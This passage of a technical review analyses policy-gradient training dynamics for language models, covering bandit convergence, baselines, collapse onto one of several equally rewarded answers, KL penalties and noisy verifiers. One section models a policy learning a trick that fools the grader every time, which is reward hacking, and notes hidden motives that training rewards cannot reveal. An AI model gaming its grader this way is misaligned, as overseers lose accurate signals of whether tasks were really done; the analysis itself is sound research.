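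Even the plain algorithm can choose a wrong arm for a very long time when there are many arms. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers two good arms with nearly equal rewards among many much worse ones. As the learner abandons the bad arms, their probability moves to the good ones. More of it goes to whichever good arm happens to be ahead, so that arm has nearly all the probability by the time the bad arms have almost none. Unless the step size is about as small as the square of the gap between the good arms' rewards (0.0004 for a gap of 0.02), the learner often settles on the slightly worse one and keeps losing reward for a very long time.

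This matters for language models because they have many possible answers, so separate training runs could settle on different ones, and the pooled answers could look like probability matching. Lattimore proved the result for a continuous-time approximation, and the ordinary step-by-step algorithm behaved the same way in his simulations.

### What a baseline does

The gradient bandit algorithm, as described above, reinforces every rewarded answer, even when the reward is lower than usual. Most practical methods subtract a baseline, such as the average recent reward, so that only rewards above it make an answer more probable. The advantage in GRPO is a reward minus such a baseline.

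In *Policy Gradient Methods*, lecture notes from Stanford, Van Roy (2025) shows that the policy concentrates on the better of two arms without a baseline when the arms give rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the step size is 0.05. When the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.94, the same algorithm behaves erratically and doesn't reliably converge, because almost every sample earns a reward and so whichever arm the learner samples usually becomes more probable. Subtracting the running average of the rewards restores steady convergence.

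By a rough calculation, a policy that starts at 50% on each arm and has no baseline has about a 28% chance of reaching 90% on the worse arm before it reaches 90% on the better one. The averaged dynamics would then take about 6,600 steps to bring it back to an even split. A baseline of 0.95 turns the typical reward of 1 into +0.05 and the rare reward of 0 into −0.95. This reduces the variance of the updates by a factor of about 20 and makes the chance of reaching 90% on the worse arm first negligible.

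A smaller step size would also help, but it would slow learning. Lattimore found that with only two arms, a step size just below the gap between their average rewards is enough for good performance. Van Roy's step size of 0.05 is well below the gap of 0.2 in his first example but above the gap of 0.02 in the second.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. In the two-arm case, a baseline b changes the average movement of the logit gap by

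−b × [p × 2η(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2ηp] = 0

so the convergence times in the table above still apply. Van Roy proves this for any number of arms, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the arm the learner has just sampled. GRPO's group average breaks this condition slightly, because it includes the answer's own reward. In a group of eight, this makes the average update 7/8 as large but leaves its direction the same. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a separate change.)

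Baselines don't always speed up learning. In the simulations by Mei and colleagues where the best arm started with a low probability, the average-reward baseline did worse than no baseline. The learner was mostly sampling a worse arm, so the baseline was close to that arm's reward. When the learner did sample the best arm, the update was scaled by only about the small difference between the two arms' rewards, so the best arm's logit rose more slowly.

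For natural policy gradient, a baseline can also change where the policy ends up. In the noise-free setting, a baseline between the rewards of the best and second-best arms makes the best arm the only one whose probability rises when the learner samples it. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that the algorithm then always finds the best arm, and quickly. However, choosing such a baseline requires knowing the best arm's reward roughly in advance.

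### From separate logits to shared parameters

In these theorems, each arm has its own logit. In a language model, all the logits depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more probable can also affect other answers and other prompts.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version of this problem. Each arm has a fixed list of features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The learner can adjust only the weights, which all the arms share.

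One of their examples has four arms that pay 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two weights, u and v. If the arms' logits are −2v, −u, v and 2u, in that order, the policy can reach the best arm from any starting point. Swapping the features of the middle two arms makes the logits −2v, v, −u and 2u. The policy can then raise the logit of the arm that pays 8 only by raising v, which lowers the best arm's logit twice as fast. Starting from u = v = 3, the policy gets stuck on the arm that pays 8. Noise does not cause this, because the updates use the exact average rewards.

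Lin and colleagues found conditions that rule out such traps. The average rewards must all differ, and some choice of weights must rank the arms in the right order. The features must also be such that, whenever arm i has a higher average reward than arms j and k, moving the weights to favour i over j doesn't lower the best arm's logit relative to k's. The move must raise it if i is the best arm or if j and k are the same arm. In symbols, if φᵢ is arm i's list of features, the inner product (φᵢ − φⱼ) · (φ_best − φₖ) can't be negative, and must be positive in those two cases.

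Under these conditions, the policy converges to the best arm almost surely, even with noisy rewards. A further proof extends this to any constant step size without the ranking condition. The O(1/t) rate also requires that the best arm's probability be unlikely to become extremely small during training. Giving each arm its own logit meets all the feature conditions, but the paper leaves neural networks and multi-step tasks open.

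Sharing across prompts can also stop a policy from maximizing on each prompt. Suppose A is right 60% of the time on one prompt and 10% of the time on another, and the two prompts are equally common. If a model had to use the same probability of answering A for both, A would be right 35% of the time on average, so the best policy would always answer B. If the first prompt were six times as common as the second, A would be right about 53% of the time, so the best policy would always answer A.

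Partial sharing can hold a policy at an intermediate value. Suppose the logit gap in favour of A is w + 4 on the first prompt and w − 4 on the second, and training can change only w. Raising w earns more on the first prompt and less on the second. If the prompts are equally common, the two effects balance when the model says A about 96% of the time on the first prompt and 1% on the second. The model then maximizes reward on neither prompt, but its answers don't follow a 60/40 split, because the balance depends on the fixed offsets as well as the odds. Competition between prompts could therefore cause a lasting spread in a network's answers.

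Van Roy notes that language-model training uses versions of the same basic algorithm. Updates still push these models towards the better answer on average whenever the weights can change one prompt's answers without affecting the others. However, no theorem here guarantees that a large network will reach the best answer. The slow start may be a bigger problem in practice, because a correct answer that begins with a probability of one in a million produces almost no rewards to learn from. Training may end long before the model has sampled that answer often enough to favour it.

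## What happens to answers that earn the same reward

Any split of probability between two equally good answers gives the same expected reward, but training still changes the split. The ordinary policy gradient update favours whichever answer is already more common, and when the model learns from random samples, which answer that is can depend on chance.

### Why the more common answer pulls ahead

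Suppose a prompt asks for a country that borders Spain, and the model answers France, Portugal or Italy. A verifier gives France and Portugal a reward of 1 and Italy a reward of 0. The average reward is the probability of a right answer, 1 − p(Italy), so France and Portugal have the same advantage:

1 − [1 − p(Italy)] = p(Italy)

On average, the gradient bandit algorithm changes each answer's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, if time is again the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the gap between their logits, so

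rate of change of ln [p(France)/p(Portugal)] = p(Italy) × [p(France) − p(Portugal)]

If the model starts with France at 40%, Portugal at 20% and Italy at 40%, this rate is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The model samples France twice as often as Portugal, so training reinforces France twice as often. Both gain from Italy's decline at first, but France gains faster. The research group Geodesic analysed this situation in a post on the forum LessWrong and called the pattern rich-get-richer dynamics.

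Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the equation for any set of rewards. If a is an answer's advantage, then for any two answers i and j

rate of change of ln (pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Geodesic gives a short proof that when two answers earn the same reward, the more probable one keeps pulling ahead. Suppose France starts out more probable than Italy. France could lose its lead only if the ratio of its probability to Italy's fell to 1. But the ratio rises as long as France is ahead and Italy still has some probability. Both would be true until the ratio first reached 1, so it can never fall that far.

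An earlier proof, by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, also shows how large the ratio is. It uses the quantity v = exp(−logit), which shrinks as an answer becomes more probable. Two answers with the same reward have v values that change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays at its initial value, c. The ratio is therefore

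p(France)/p(Portugal) = v(Portugal)/v(France) = 1 + c/v(France)

and it rises as v(France) falls. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader eventually takes all the probability. It does, because the average updates to the logits add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. Italy's logit falls without limit, so the other two must rise without limit in total. That drives v(France) to zero, while v(Portugal) can't fall below c. The only exception is an exactly even start, from which the averaged update keeps the two right answers level.

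### How fast the lead grows

Sinha and colleagues conclude from their equation that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse onto one answer is inevitable. Exponential growth would require pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ to stay above some positive level. It can't, because the advantage that France and Portugal share is the probability of Italy, and training removes Italy. The averaged update gives these figures for the 40/20/40 start:

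| Step size × steps | France | Portugal | Italy | Ratio of France to Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 72.7% | 20.0% | 7.3% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 8.9% | 0.6% | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.05% | 31.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.005% | 100 |

The ratio reaches about 10 by time 100, and from then on it grows roughly as the square root of time. If the log-ratio had kept growing at its initial rate of 0.08, the ratio would have reached almost 6,000 by time 100.

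To see why, shift the logits so that they sum to zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Late in training v(Portugal) is close to c, so p(Italy) is close to c × v(France)². The quantity v(France) then falls at a rate of about c × v(France)³, which gives

v(France) ≈ 1/√(2ct), and so p(France)/p(Portugal) ≈ √(2c³t)

For this starting point 2c³ equals 1, so the ratio is close to √t. Italy's probability falls much faster, roughly as 1/(2t). A model can therefore stop making mistakes long before it stops varying among right answers. When Italy's probability is about 0.5%, Portugal's is still almost 9%.

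The original GRPO makes the ratio grow faster by dividing each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. With large groups, the ratio then grows in proportion to time instead of the square root of time. But once Italy is so rare that most groups contain only right answers, those groups contribute nothing, and growth slows to the square-root rate again.

Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm, but their theorem covers only the ordinary gradient. Under the natural policy gradient, which cancels the effect of how often the model samples each answer, the log-ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference in reward. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that two answers with the same reward therefore keep their starting ratio. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty adds terms to the equation that can stop the ratio from growing.

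*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about GRPO for a similar reason. In its model, GRPO preserves the relative probabilities of correct solutions, although random sampling can still make them drift. The same model predicts winner-takes-all collapse for STaR, which trains a language model on its own correct solutions. The disagreement over GRPO is about how an update changes probabilities. A language model's answers share weights, so neither description necessarily fits it exactly.

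### When nothing does better or worse

If all three countries always earned a reward of 1, the exact gradient would be zero. GRPO's sampled groups would also produce no gradient, as *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) confirms, so the policy would keep its initial spread.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to a large language model. It predicts how common a behaviour will become from its frequency before reward training and from how much better it scores than the alternatives. A behaviour that scores the same as the alternatives should stay at its initial frequency. This is consistent with the rich-get-richer result because the alternatives include failures. France scores better than the average of Portugal and Italy, so it would still become more common.

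A related equation in the report predicts how much the reward will rise. After the company fitted one constant to a single run, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This supports the general approach, but it doesn't directly test whether behaviours with no advantage stay as common as they were.

Noisy rewards can lead a model to favor one of two equally rewarded answers even when the exact gradient is zero. Suppose A and B are each right half the time, and the model learns from one sample per step with a baseline of 0.5. Each step changes the logit gap slightly and is equally likely to favor A or B. At a step size of 0.1, one answer reaches 90% probability after roughly 2,400 steps on average. The movement slows as either answer approaches 100%, so the policy spends more and more of its time near one extreme or the other.

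Random drift also affects near-ties. If A is right 51% of the time and B 49%, the averaged update takes about 3,300 steps to bring A from 50% to 90% at the same step size. Random drift takes fewer steps to move the probability that far, and B has roughly a 15% chance of reaching 90% before A does. Smaller steps make this less likely.

### How sampling picks a different winner in each run

An even split between equally rewarded answers is unstable when the model learns from samples. Suppose France and Portugal each earn a reward of 1 and start at 25%, while Italy earns 0 and starts at 50%. If the first group of four answers contains France twice and Italy twice, the average reward is 0.5, so each France has an advantage of +0.5 and each Italy −0.5. With a step size of 1 and the update averaged over the group, the policy moves to about 33% France, 26% Portugal and 41% Italy. Portugal gains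 less than France only because the model didn't sample it. France is now more likely to appear in the next group, where it can gain again.

Geodesic simulated this with RLOO on two equally good answers and one worse one. Separate runs from the same symmetric start ended with very different splits between the two good answers. The splits varied less with large batches and many small steps, because these follow the exact gradient more closely than small batches and a few large steps.

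*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. The typical fluctuation in each update is proportional to the step size and to 1/√G, where G is the number of answers in a group. If the step size times the number of steps stays fixed, the early variance between runs is therefore roughly proportional to the step size divided by G, so making groups four times larger roughly halves the typical early difference between runs.

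The averaged dynamics then amplify these early differences, so a run keeps moving towards whichever answer, France or Portugal, gained an early lead by chance. Chance matters most at the beginning, when the two are level and the large share of wrong answers gives both a large advantage. Later, the leading answer supplies most of the correct samples, so reversing the order takes a much longer streak of luck. Runs can therefore differ widely from one another even though each gives mostly one answer.

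*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found the same pattern in GRPO simulations with three correct tokens. Even when all three started with equal probability, each policy collapsed onto one of them within 300 steps, while the total probability of a correct token stayed high. Unequal starts made the collapse faster and its outcome more predictable. The paper describes the collapse as irreversible once the model almost never samples a token. In the toy model, that token's probability never reaches zero, but the reward does not favor raising it again because another token earns just as much.

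### When a worse answer leads for a long time

A policy can also learn a more common behavior first, even if a rarer one earns slightly more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly but could also use a trick that fools the grader every time. Honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, the trick earns 1 and failed attempts earn 0. The policy learns the trick if it starts out as common as honest attempts, but if the trick starts out rare, the policy first learns to complete tasks honestly and switches to the trick later.

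If the policy starts with 30% honest attempts, 10% tricks and 60% failures, the averaged update raises honest attempts to a peak of about 76% at time 16. Tricks become as likely as honest attempts at about time 41 and reach 90% at about time 73. If the policy instead starts with 30% honest attempts, 1% tricks and 69% failures, honest attempts have 99.9% of the probability at about time 2,950, and tricks don't become as likely until about time 6,200, or 124,000 steps with a step size of 0.05.

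An earlier simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the initial ranking of answers can greatly affect training time. The policy started with 94% of its probability on one answer and 5% and 1% on the two others. It was close to optimal after 100 iterations when the best answer started at 5%, but when the best answer started at 1%, the policy first moved towards a worse answer and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

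These examples also count against Sinha and colleagues' claim that the initial values of probability times advantage determine the winner. When the trick starts at 1% probability, that product is 0.165 for honest attempts and 0.0075 for the trick, yet the trick eventually wins. The claim holds for equally good answers under exact updates, but not when one answer is better.

Sampling makes the timing less predictable. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, some runs sampled the trick early by chance and learned it, even from starting points where the exact gradient would still have favoured honest attempts at the end of training. A trained model that almost always gives one answer may therefore have found the best answer, settled by chance on one of several that earn the same reward, or not yet switched to a better one.

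### From three answers to a language model

Geodesic's toy model has one prompt, three answers and a separate logit for each answer. The researchers say that it doesn't prove language models behave this way, and ask what would change with more answers, several tasks or a different way of turning parameters into probabilities. The model also leaves out the KL penalty and shared weights between prompts, either of which could change how one answer's lead over the others develops.

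An answer that the model can reach through many texts may also start out more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid where 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward at both. The policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the one with more paths almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. The researchers propose dividing the reward for each outcome by how often the model produces it.

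Barzdukas and colleagues came closer to testing a tie in a language model. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate a mixture of three behaviours. Each behaviour was to answer questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refuse later ones. The cutoff was 2024 in 80% of the training examples, 2025 in 15% and 2026 in 5%.

The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 behaviours should do equally well. The share of the 2025 behaviour rose to 81%, leaving at most 19% for the 2026 behaviour. The ratio between them grew from about 3 in the training examples to at least 4.3. This fits the rich-get-richer prediction, but the evidence is weak because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers measured behaviours from text generated at temperature zero, which exaggerates any lead.

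The 2026 behaviour hadn't disappeared, though. Its share rose to 96% when the researchers next rewarded answers to questions labelled 2026. Before that second round, the 2025 and 2026 behaviours could earn the same reward in training and still differ on questions the training didn't cover. Geodesic makes a similar point with a model of hidden motives. If two motives lead to equally good results in training, the one that was more common at the start comes to dominate, and the rewards don't show which one that was.

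## How a penalty for leaving the original model keeps some spread

Without a penalty, reward training on the 60/40 task keeps pushing the policy towards always saying A. A KL penalty stops the policy before it gets there, because each further move away from the reference model adds a larger penalty than the last. We can find where it stops with a short calculation.

### The best policy under a penalty

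With a penalty of weight β, training tries to maximize

J = Σ π(y) r̄(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where r̄(y) is the average reward of answer y. To find the best policy, define a distribution G that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its average reward:

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp[r̄(y)/β] / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r̄(y) = β ln [G(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting that into J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

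J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/G(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of the policy from G, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore G, known as a Gibbs distribution. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, call it the target distribution, since training with the penalty amounts to moving the policy towards it.

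As with expected reward alone, noise affects this target only through the averages r̄(y). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) derives the same formula in a different way and states it in terms of each action's expected payoff.

Training averages the rewards before the exponential applies, so only the averages matter. A method that selects individual winning answers can behave differently. Suppose a developer samples answers from a reference model that says A half the time, keeps the winners and trains a new model to imitate them. A supplies 60% of the wins, so the new model says A 60% of the time, which is exact probability matching. Repeating the procedure with each new model breaks the match, raising A's share to 69% in the second round and 77% in the third.

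An entropy bonus is a special case of the KL penalty. If the reference model gives each of n answers the same probability, the KL divergence equals ln n minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. When a developer uses both, with weight β on the KL penalty and η on the entropy bonus, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes proportional to

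π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp[r̄(y)/(β+η)]

The bonus flattens the reference model's preferences, and both terms weaken the effect of the reward.

For language models, the choice of reference matters a lot because most possible tokens are wrong. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy chooses the right token only 18% of the time, because the small probabilities of the other 99,999 add up to 82%. With a KL penalty of the same weight and a reference model that already chooses the right token half the time, the best policy chooses it 99.995% of the time.

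### The guessing task with a penalty

With a uniform reference model, the odds of A against B in the 60/40 task are exp(0.2/β), where 0.2 is the gap between the average rewards. With any other reference model, the odds are exp(0.2/β) times that model's own odds of A against B. The table gives the best probability of saying A for three reference models.

| β | Reference says A 50% of the time | Reference says A 60% of the time | Reference says A 10% of the time |
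|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 64.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.493 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 91.7% | 45.1% |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 85.8% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A uniform reference leads to exact matching only when β is about 0.493, which is 0.2 divided by ln 1.5. This value depends on the size of the reward. If a right guess earned 10 points instead of 1, the gap would grow from 0.2 points to 2, and the best policy at the same β would choose A 98% of the time. A probability matcher would still choose A 60% of the time, because A would still be right in 60% of rounds.

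Reward training also breaks matching when the reference model already matches. If A is right 60% of the time, a model trained to imitate a record of right answers will answer A 60% of the time. Reward training then raises that share above 60%, however large β is. The penalty limits the increase, but it contains no information about how often A is right.

In the last column, the penalty can outweigh the reward. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces B more often than A even though A wins more, because the reference model gives B a much higher probability. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.091.

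The same formula applies to a language model that writes long responses, provided the reward depends only on the final answer. Responses that end in A have the same relative probabilities in the target as in the reference model, so the penalty can preserve a wide range of wording even when nearly every response gives the same answer.

### Why a small β leaves so little

GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio between two answers' probabilities to argue that the usual training goal often has almost no spread at its optimum. For any two answers,

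ln [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r̄(y₁) − r̄(y₂)]/β

When the reference probabilities are equal, the odds favoring the better answer grow exponentially with the difference in reward. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Even if A were right 51% of the time and B 49%, the target odds would be about 485 million to one in favor of A.

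When the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the answers keep their reference odds at every β. If a model names France twice as often as Portugal before training, and both are right, France is also twice as likely as Portugal under the target. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't make a rare right answer more likely relative to a common one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one right answer was 15 times as likely as another under the reference model and was still 15 times as likely after training.

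When one answer has a higher reward and the other a higher reference probability, β determines which is more common. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the higher-reward group becomes more common when β falls below about 0.132. As predicted, the calculated optimum favoured the group with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.1.

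When the right answers earn equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them. If the reference model favored one of two right answers 15 to 1, the target still gives the rarer one about 6% of the probability, and if it favored neither, the target is even. "Designed to mode collapse" is therefore too strong a description of this case. It fits unequal rewards much better, because a small β then puts almost all the probability on the best answer.

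The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred. (A modified reward called MARA kept both numbers in many runs.)

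The target distribution can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because it gives 1 a higher probability. Those runs more likely came from chance in the early samples, which the rich-get-richer dynamics then amplified. A small penalty does little to stop this. If two answers have the same average reward and the same reference probability, the penalty pulls the logit gap between them back towards zero. But near an even split, with β = 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, it takes almost 14,000 steps to halve the gap, several times longer than random drift typically takes to bring one answer to 90% probability.

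### Non-zero probability is a weak guarantee

Juneja and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They train one model to write plausible but wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, using a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both. They point out that an exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the target distribution does too. They conclude that the error-writing model can't collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

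Both results follow from the mathematics, but they use different standards for collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if all the high-reward answers have high probability. Juneja and colleagues require only that no probability be exactly zero. In the guessing task with a uniform reference and β = 0.01, the target distribution gives B a probability of about 1 in 485 million. That isn't zero, but someone who samples the model a few thousand times is unlikely to see B.

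A softmax policy with finite logits gives every answer non-zero probability even without a penalty. The penalty creates a best policy at finite logits, where the rarer answers have a fixed probability instead of one that keeps shrinking. Whether that probability is large enough to matter depends on the penalty weight β, since Juneja and colleagues note that the target concentrates near the best answers as β approaches zero.

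Their experiments don't settle the question of spread either. Removing the entropy bonus lowered the average accuracy of a model guided by their error detector from 85.2% to 80.9%. This suggests that the bonus helped training, but accuracy doesn't measure how varied the generated errors were.

### The dispute over forward and reverse KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and many researchers attribute collapse to the direction used in training. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio over the policy's own answers, so it heavily penalizes the policy for producing answers that are very unlikely under the target. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it heavily penalizes the policy for missing answers the target often produces. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

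These descriptions come from cases in which the policy can't copy the target. Suppose the target has two separate peaks and the policy can only be a single bell curve. Minimizing reverse KL typically places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both, including the empty region between them. If the policy can take any shape, both directions have the same minimum, the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues show a flexible policy reproducing several peaks under either direction. A language model isn't restricted to a single peak, although its shared weights may still prevent it from copying a target exactly.

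*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless identifies reverse KL as the cause of collapse in methods such as GRPO. The paper starts from an objective that adds entropy, weighted by α, to the reward. Maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to a target distribution proportional to exp(reward/α). Since GRPO has no entropy bonus, the paper lets α approach zero, which concentrates the target on the highest-reward answer. But minimizing forward KL to a target with only one answer would also put all the probability on that answer, so in this argument the collapse comes from the target rather than the direction of the KL.

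The proposed method keeps α above zero and fits the policy to a target built from each group of sampled answers. It scored 43.9% on a set of text-based optimization problems, while GRPO scored 40.1%. The method changes both the target and how the policy is fitted to it, so this result doesn't show that the direction caused the gain.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show that the usual labels can even be backwards. They consider a model that has an old behaviour and is learning a new one. Imitation minimizes forward KL, but if the data contain only the new behaviour, the loss includes the term −ln(1 − w), where w is the probability of the old behaviour. That term is lowest at w = 0, so the model drops the old behaviour entirely. Minimizing reverse KL towards a target that includes both behaviours keeps both. *Reinforcement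 Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar reversal, in which reward training can improve a new behaviour while leaving older ones largely intact.

A related proposal replaces the KL penalty itself with its forward version, −β Σ π_ref(y) ln [π_ref(y)/π(y)]. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy then has a different form:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / [Λ − r̄(y)]

where Λ is a number, larger than any of the rewards, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also prove that this goal is generally not equivalent to minimizing forward KL towards any fixed target, so the mass-covering label doesn't automatically carry over.

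In the guessing task with a uniform reference, the forward penalty gives A a probability of 80.9% at β = 0.1 and 97.6% at β = 0.01, compared with 88.1% and almost exactly 100% under the usual penalty. The direction of the penalty matters when rewards differ because, as β falls, the worse answer's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty but exponentially under the usual one. When two answers earn the same reward, both penalties preserve their reference odds, so neither makes a rare right answer more likely relative to a common one.

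The extra spread isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model trained on mathematics, and found that reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for the task. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL. Its method, which keeps referring back to the initial policy, improved single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics and on writing database queries. These results concern different methods and tasks, so neither shows that one direction is better in general.

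### Whether the penalty only delays collapse

Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty "merely opposes" the pressure towards collapse, which they trace to expected reward itself, and that developers have to tune the penalty carefully. Their equation for the ratio between two answers can test this. With a penalty, the reward of each answer in the equation becomes

r̄(y) − β ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

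and the advantage becomes this quantity minus its average over the policy. An answer that has become more common than it was in the reference model now counts as less rewarding. The averaged update stops only when the adjusted reward is the same for every answer, which is the condition that defines the Gibbs distribution. The original equation, without this adjustment, therefore doesn't describe training with a penalty.

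In the question about Spain's neighbours, if the earlier starting model (40% France, 20% Portugal, 40% Italy) is also the reference, the ratio of France to Portugal should end where it began, at 2. With β = 0.01, the averaged update first raises the ratio to about 8 at around time 200, where time is the step size times the number of steps. The ratio then falls to slightly below 3 by time 1,000. Without the penalty, it would have reached almost 32 by then and would still be growing.

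In this example, the penalty eventually reverses the collapse, and any positive β would do the same under exact updates. Sinha and colleagues' practical warning still holds for small values of β. At β = 0.001, the ratio climbs higher and takes at least ten times as long to return, so a developer who stops training early could end up with a much more lopsided model than the target implies. With sampled updates, the model may also go so long without producing Portugal that the penalty has almost no opportunity to bring it back.

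When answers have different rewards, the choice of β matters even with exact updates and unlimited training time. A larger β keeps more probability on the worse answer, which lowers the average reward. In the guessing task with a uniform reference, the best policy under the penalty wins 57.6% of rounds at β = 0.1, compared with 60% for a model that always says A.

### How large the penalty is in practice

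GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value, and they test values from 0.001 to 0.1 on the 1-or-2 task. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, values near 0.001 allow almost no spread between answers whose average rewards differ noticeably.

The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on its weight, β. In the guessing task, the original GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which is about 0.49. This roughly doubles the reward gap but leaves the penalty unchanged. With large groups, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the policy settles at choosing A about 98% of the time, compared with 88% without the division.

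When β is small, training may also never come close to the target. At β = 0.01 in the guessing task, the target is odds of 485 million to one, and the averaged update would need more than a billion units of time to reach them even without a penalty slowing it. Any visible spread in such a model would come mainly from unfinished training. To test whether the penalty is maintaining the spread, a developer could continue training and check whether the frequencies settle at the values the formula predicts.

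Some developers leave the penalty out. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes that reward training is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL towards a reward-adjusted reference only when the penalty is on, and that not all results from training with verifiers meet this condition. With β = 0, the original model still affects the outcome, because it supplies the starting probabilities and the first answers that training can reward. But if training moves the model away from those starting probabilities, nothing in the objective pulls it back.

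## Training language models on noisy and random rewards

The noise in the guessing task comes from the task itself, because nobody can know in advance which answer will be right. When developers train language models on mathematics or code, each answer is usually either right or wrong, and the noise comes from the verifier. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because the reference answer is written as 1/3, and a language model acting as a judge may accept a wrong solution because of how the solution opens. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of verifier on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

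### How verifier errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose a verifier passes wrong answers at a rate δFP (false positives) and fails right answers at a rate δFN (false negatives). A right answer then earns 1 − δFN on average and a wrong answer earns δFP. The gap between them is

J = 1 − δFP − δFN

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often. If w is the probability that the policy gives a right answer, the expected reward is

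w(1 − δFN) + (1 − w)δFP = δFP + Jw

As in the guessing task, this is a straight line, so the best w is 1 whenever J is positive, however small J is.

The 60/40 task is a special case of training with a noisy verifier. If A counts as the right answer and the verifier makes each kind of error 40% of the time, it rewards A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so J = 0.2. Experiments with noisy verifiers therefore indirectly test whether models match probabilities or maximize reward.

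### The switch from learning to unlearning

*Rate or Fate?* models GRPO as a bandit problem. It groups a model's many possible responses into a few recurring ways of solving the problem and treats each group as an arm. In the simplest version, with one right arm and one wrong arm, the averaged update is

rate of change of w = η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. The last factor is the same one that slows the gradient bandit algorithm near 0% and 100%. Everything else on the right is positive except J, so J alone decides the direction. The model learns if J is positive and unlearns if J is negative, and at J = 0 it only drifts.

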